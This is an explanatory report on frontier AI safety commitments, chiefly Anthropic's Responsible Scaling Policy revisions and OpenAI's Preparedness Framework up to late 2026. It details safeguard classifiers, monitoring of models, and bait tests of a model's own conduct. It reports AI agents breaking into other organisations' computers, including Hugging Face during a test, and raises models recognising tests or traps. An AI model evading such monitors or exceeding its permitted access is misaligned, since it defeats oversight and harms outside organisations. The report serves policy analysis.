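These are mostly simple facts that a company could confirm or a journalist could check, so they are easier to enforce through publicity than a promise of "robust" controls. But a company can meet every date before its auditor has tested anything, and one that aimed for a January meeting but held it in March would still have kept the last promise.

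The government's side of the arrangement is a task force that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A body with that purpose may be reluctant to press an American developer to slow down.

### The three pledges compared

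| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Mixed: some concrete measures, many general aims, no deadline, and only models more powerful than existing ones where models are mentioned | Highest: a published framework with thresholds, a deadline and a promise to stop in the extreme case, but each company sets its own thresholds | Clear about who checks the controls, vague about how strict they must be; first deadlines added in December 2026 |
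| Verification | No official check; companies promised public reports on new models within the scope | No official check; companies promised to publish a framework and explain how they carry it out | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, with no promise to publish their findings |
| Sanction | None | None | None |

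## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

In September 2023, well before it signed the Seoul pledge, Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. In it, the company committed to pause work on dangerous models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, having never announced a pause under the policy, so nobody had seen whether it would keep its promise when that required a real sacrifice.

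### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that laboratories observe when they handle dangerous germs. The higher the level, the stricter the precautions. The original procedure had four steps, some of which appear in the log of changes at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

1. Researchers tested a model for dangerous abilities whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months as they improved it after training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.
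2. They compared the results with a capability threshold. To leave a margin for error, the tests had to give warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold.
3. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to bring in the safeguards of the next level. Some protect the model's weights from thieves, and others stop users from misusing the model.
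4. If those safeguards were not ready, the company had to pause training or hold back the model until they were.

Anthropic described ASL-2, which suited the models of the time, and ASL-3 in detail. Although it had promised to wait for safeguards, it left those for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that it had not yet known what models at those levels would need.

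Anthropic hoped that, besides restraining its own development, the policy would make staff work faster on safeguards by making launches depend on them. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and that a crossed threshold would provide evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act. It hoped governments would be ready to help by the time a model needed protection that no company could supply alone.

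Version 2.0, released in October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted small lapses in the first year. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests may have underestimated a model because they left out basic techniques for getting its best performance. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

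In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It could now reach ASL-3 without having settled the tests for ASL-4. But it kept the central pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### Biological weapons and the activation of ASL-3

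Anthropic has acted in full on one threshold, the one for helping people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Its models eventually passed most of the tests that researchers could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, because making a weapon takes more than correct answers. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

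Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. If a user asks, for example, how to grow a dangerous bacterium, access controls establish whether the user is an ordinary customer or a vetted researcher with an exemption. Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise dangerous content, check the question and then the answer as the main model writes it, so they can stop the answer partway through. Other software reviews conversations afterwards, with a simpler model passing anything suspicious to a more capable one. If the user has found a new jailbreak, staff patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

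Anthropic also made specific plans to protect the weights. An employee would need a colleague's approval for temporary access, computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could not rule this out. The if-then commitment had worked much as intended. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that some other companies then introduced similar ones. It also says it could apply the safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", so the episode does not show what it would have done if they had been much more burdensome.

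Even here, Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak could allow more easily than a theft. That argument is sensible for the risk of amateurs with biological weapons, but the timing made the change look convenient.

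Safeguards can also fail after a company activates them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name. The company retroactively raised its risk estimate for that period, though not above "low".

### What the policy said about competitors

The promise to pause always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how this exception changed. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but write in their own names. A footnote to version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A competitor's market lead alone would not have qualified.

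The clause became much broader in version 2. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent protection. Ordinary competition between developers could easily meet that condition. In return, the company promised to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in 2025.

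In version 3.0, Anthropic moved the subject from a footnote to an appendix and reversed its direction. The old clause let the company weaken its safeguards because of what rivals did, while Appendix A obliges it to strengthen them in three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
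- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.
- One competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

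None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, although Anthropic gave that prospect as its reason for rewriting the policy. The first two also apply only to highly capable models, a term that version 3.0 currently ties to the automation of AI research. If a model could help experts design a new virus but could not greatly speed up AI research, Appendix A would not require a delay even if Anthropic were far ahead.

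### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon, made by people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
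| New weapons potentially far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument, but good enough for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, their behaviour and how staff monitor them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
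| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and test the models' alignment and safeguards | Strong arguments covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also removed its general pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan.

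The difference is clearest in security. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. Security Level 4 is meant to stop theft by hostile states, and Anthropic's old policy called for it as the ASL-4 security standard. In version 3.0, this level appears only among the recommendations. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a modest state weapons programme, and the company's defences would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to wait for better security or invoke the competitor clause, whereas version 3.0 lets it proceed with its existing protection if it discloses the gap.

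Anthropic also replaced a threshold for AI research. In version 2.2 of the policy, a model crossed this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

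Anthropic also left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the new list, along with cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment. It gave no reason in the policy, but Williams and Freund suppose that it had come to see these risks as unlikely causes of catastrophe. The omission of cyber operations looked worse after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers that same year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, called it odd to exclude cyber risks "even now".

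Anthropic kept much else, including the ASL-3 protections, the senior employee responsible for the policy, the confidential channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures. It also kept a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence employees' safety concerns.

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the weaker promise. One is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a Risk Report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In it, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

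Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If that small added risk is a major reason for going ahead, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. In that case, the company must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

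Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such a case works. To argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic made eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret. It then supported each claim and listed ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment, which is unusual because the report is about whether Claude can be trusted.

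The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had met two, one of which was only to launch its security research projects.

Another, more demanding goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Outsiders can see the goal and its deadline, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

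### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that it faced a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on every developer's models and the old policy limited only the danger from its own. If Anthropic paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its influence on the industry and its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

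The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would replace it at the frontier. It also overlooks that a leading company that keeps going gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Dario Amodei acknowledged this tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leader can pull others towards better practice but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. However, he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

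A second argument for version 3.0 is that the old rules discouraged honest assessments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a post that Williams and Freund cite. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. When test results are ambiguous, as they were for biological weapons, the decision depends heavily on the judgment of people who work for the company that would have to add the safeguards or pause, so a strict rule can lead to optimistic assessments instead of better safeguards.

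Anthropic also found that some of its requirements might be impossible to meet alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable intelligence services, as "currently not possible", and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to become more willing to act as models became more dangerous, but says policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth instead. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

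### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic never trained or released a model in open defiance of its pause pledge, so it withdrew the pledge without first breaking it. Critics reply that this makes little difference, because people valued the pledge as a commitment to stop even when stopping became hard, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

The competitor clause had made the pledge conditional all along, as the company's defenders can point out, but Anthropic put that clause in a footnote and the pledge at the front of the policy. Williams and Freund found that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky himself called the biggest change in version 3.0 the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, though others maintain that the commitments had been more than implied.

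The change also has a practical drawback. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach and might have led to public anger or regulation. A pause would have shown governments that a company with billions of dollars at stake considered the danger serious. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would get the same attention, even if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and announce the release anyway. They were less worried about the change than others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and because the competitor clause had always made the commitment conditional.

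Their defence of the change compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. The third option was to drop the promise and say so. They preferred the third because it is "better to be honest about real-world constraints" than to keep a commitment that the company would not follow.

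This reasoning is sound if Anthropic was never going to pause. It also means that for more than two years, the original promise gave the public less protection than it appeared to.

### Who grades the reports

Anthropic sets the Roadmap's goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report both covered a highly capable model and was so heavily redacted that readers could not assess its conclusions. The company's officers and governing bodies decided whether a report met these conditions. Anthropic argued that few organisations were equipped for such reviews. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers, for instance by promising to hire them.

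Anthropic went further than it had to by giving METR non-public material for a review of the section on automated research in its first Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". When METR (2026) published an updated review in May 2026, it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Such blunt criticism suggests that METR did not depend on pleasing the company.

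The next review was weakened instead by redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using access to private data and staff. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons come from competition, which limits what even a company that has invited inspection will disclose.

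### Effects on rivals and on the law

By early 2026, eleven other companies had frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund feared that these companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Anthropic had long argued that rivals copy its good practices, so it can't easily claim that they would ignore a retreat. Anthropic responds that rivals may also copy the new documents, and that because it has promised to match better safeguards, rivals' improvements can influence its own practice.

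Another objection accepts Anthropic's argument that only collective action can make AI safe, and concludes that the company should push hard for laws that bind everyone. In March 2026, Williams and Freund judged that Anthropic was doing less than its argument required, though they recognised how unfavourable the politics were. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation did not look likely. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development. This partly answers the criticism, but the proposal came nine months after Anthropic ended the pause commitment that such a law could replace.

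Anthropic could have made some improvements without action from rivals or legislators. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Neither would have put the company far behind its competitors. They still viewed version 3.0 favourably on balance, and thought its value would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

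### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that the company remains free to pause when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and gave it a say over who conducts them.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It now lies where a model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
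- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the research threshold again and limited guaranteed access to completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance had it.

Version 3.1 restored some of the old language on pausing, but not the obligation to pause. Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. The changes to the Trust's powers matter more because they let a body outside management demand a review that management might not want.

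The research threshold took the most work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in a single year. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g² at the doubled rate. Making researchers twice as productive may not double the rate, because twice the research effort does not necessarily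 produce twice the results.

Version 3.4 also addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend would not point to further acceleration. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. It also means that a company can depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold.

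### The threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

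Outsiders already suspected as much. Anthropic had written in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that the figure was 1.97, which is hard to distinguish from two given the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the private evidence, concluded from METR's public report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had crossed it.

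The announcement offers some support for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic made a declaration once doing so no longer risked a pause, and based it on a forecast without waiting for proof. But Anthropic was also under other pressure to make the declaration. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and METR had published its doubts five days earlier. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company told investors more promptly than the general public.

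Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its own plan, including the security projects, detailed logs and alignment tests. It should also make outside review of heavily redacted reports compulsory, though it is unclear for which models, because the company maintains that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not itself crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, a similar finding about a model would have called for security against state-level thieves, and a pause if that security was not ready. Version 3.4 requires a delay only in the situations listed in Appendix A. Later that month, Anthropic did postpone training its next frontier model, which Amodei described as proactive, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

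## OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and other developers' safety frameworks

Five years before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI promised to stop competing to build advanced AI if a careful rival was about to succeed. OpenAI now relies mainly on its Preparedness Framework, which is similar to Anthropic's policy. In 2026, an OpenAI model reached the framework's highest level of danger for the first time. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have safety frameworks, and most of these also let the company take its rivals into account.

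### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit research organisation. The organisation aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It feared that the final stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

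The promise was meant to solve the collective action problem, because two developers that join forces no longer need to hurry. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody to judge whether a rival was careful enough or close enough. Two developers could each consider themselves the safer one and wait for the other to stop competing. Such a deal might also be hard to defend under antitrust law, since it would remove a competitor from the market.

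OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI has since abandoned the cap. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the new principles the company published in April 2026. OpenAI now expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

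OpenAI did not formally withdraw the old promise, which was still in the Charter on its website in late June 2026. By then, keeping it would have been very expensive. Desmarais reported that Anthropic's valuation had caught up with OpenAI's, so the rival with perhaps the best claim to OpenAI's help was also one of its strongest competitors.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

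| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model helps people with basic technical training create known threats | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
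| Self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | It outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development as well. Until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level, it must "halt further development".

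The last entry in the table shows why frameworks are hard to compare. OpenAI's speed test requires a generation of progress to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's research threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not met OpenAI's speed test.

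Suppose OpenAI is preparing to release a new model. Staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would try to get around the refusals. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger protection.

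OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and may act without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Unless the board intervenes, the chief executive, who is responsible for OpenAI's commercial success, therefore also controls the decision about whether a product is safe enough to sell.

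### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the remaining risk was high or lower.

Staff measured the remaining risk by repeating the ability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI later called this approach flawed. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will score badly on a test about them, even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer. Under the 2025 version, staff must instead show how well each safeguard works, for example by measuring how long attackers need to defeat it.

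OpenAI also changed which risks it tracks. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It removed persuasion altogether, arguing that the problem needed solutions from society as a whole and did not fit its definition of severe harm. In 2023, it had defined the critical level for persuasion as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denied that this excused OpenAI from watching for it. An evaluation of the change generated by OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research category.

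Some of the changes made the framework stricter. In 2023, a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity if it could exploit flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. The 2025 definition requires success against many well-protected critical systems, which is a much more realistic threshold for a model to reach.

OpenAI's commitment to outside checks weakened between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In 2025, it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decided that a model needed deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It also replaced its planned emergency drills for staff, which were to be held at least once a year, with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

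The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to AI systems that misbehave inside the company. But it concluded that the framework did not commit OpenAI to much, because the company had not said how certain it needed to be that a safeguard worked. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" does leave this open, so an executive could follow the framework whether they required a safeguard to stop 90 per cent of attacks or 99.9 per cent.

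### If a rival is less careful

In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company introduced its competitor clause in one sentence. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must meet four conditions first:

- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements.
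- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's old clause, which could apply when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. The public acknowledgement also makes it harder for OpenAI to lower its safeguards quietly. The fourth condition only slightly limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 2. OpenAI could go down to 3, and so could every other developer with the same clause, which would leave them all just above the least careful company.

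The third condition concerns marginal risk, the risk that OpenAI would add to what already exists. A small addition may look acceptable on its own, but the additions accumulate if several companies reason the same way. If five developers each raise the risk of a catastrophe by 3 per cent, the risk rises by about 16 per cent (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16).

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's safeguards without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are adequate, it considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to that judgment.

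### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened security, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

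OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

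Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it combined several previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let an attacker run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to take full control. These results are stronger evidence than a test score because the flaws were real and the model could not have memorised them.

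OpenAI had to guard against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also used separate software to detect abuse and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

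To test Astra's own conduct, OpenAI gave it very difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open as bait. Astra never took the bait, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took it in 56 per cent of tests. The result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided it.

The framework affected how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI reported unwelcome results before the launch, delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to some of its most valuable abilities. But the company had said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it didn't do so in time. When it announced Astra's designation, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version, whose detailed examples of safeguards cover only High models.

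Outsiders therefore had no published standard for a Critical model against which to check OpenAI's conclusion that its safeguards were good enough. Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development is also debatable. The company paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, which it could argue were the safeguards the rule required. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all of the work until it had written down a standard for Critical models.

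### A rewrite without a publication date

OpenAI announced a revision to its framework on 18 August 2026, two weeks before Astra's designation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and release. The immediate reason was that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, before OpenAI had released the model publicly. A framework built mainly around release decisions was poorly suited to preventing such a breach.

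Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and for all tests in which its strongest models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, an expense that a rival can avoid by not monitoring.

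OpenAI has published parts of a new approach, but apparently not the new framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

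OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. These practices are more detailed than the 2025 framework's rules for training. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a post more easily than one written into its framework, because changes to the framework have to go through the Safety Advisory Group.

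OpenAI also asked for standards that would apply to its competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. That uncertainty also matters for the competitor clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

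OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it chose at random among four equally likely words, while a better model that raises the probability to one half has a perplexity of 2.

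The measure is simple but would be difficult to enforce. According to InfoCom, Pachocki himself acknowledged that values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal software, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company also did not say who would enforce the limits.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

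Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and released a second version in February 2025 and a third in September 2025. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The third version added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

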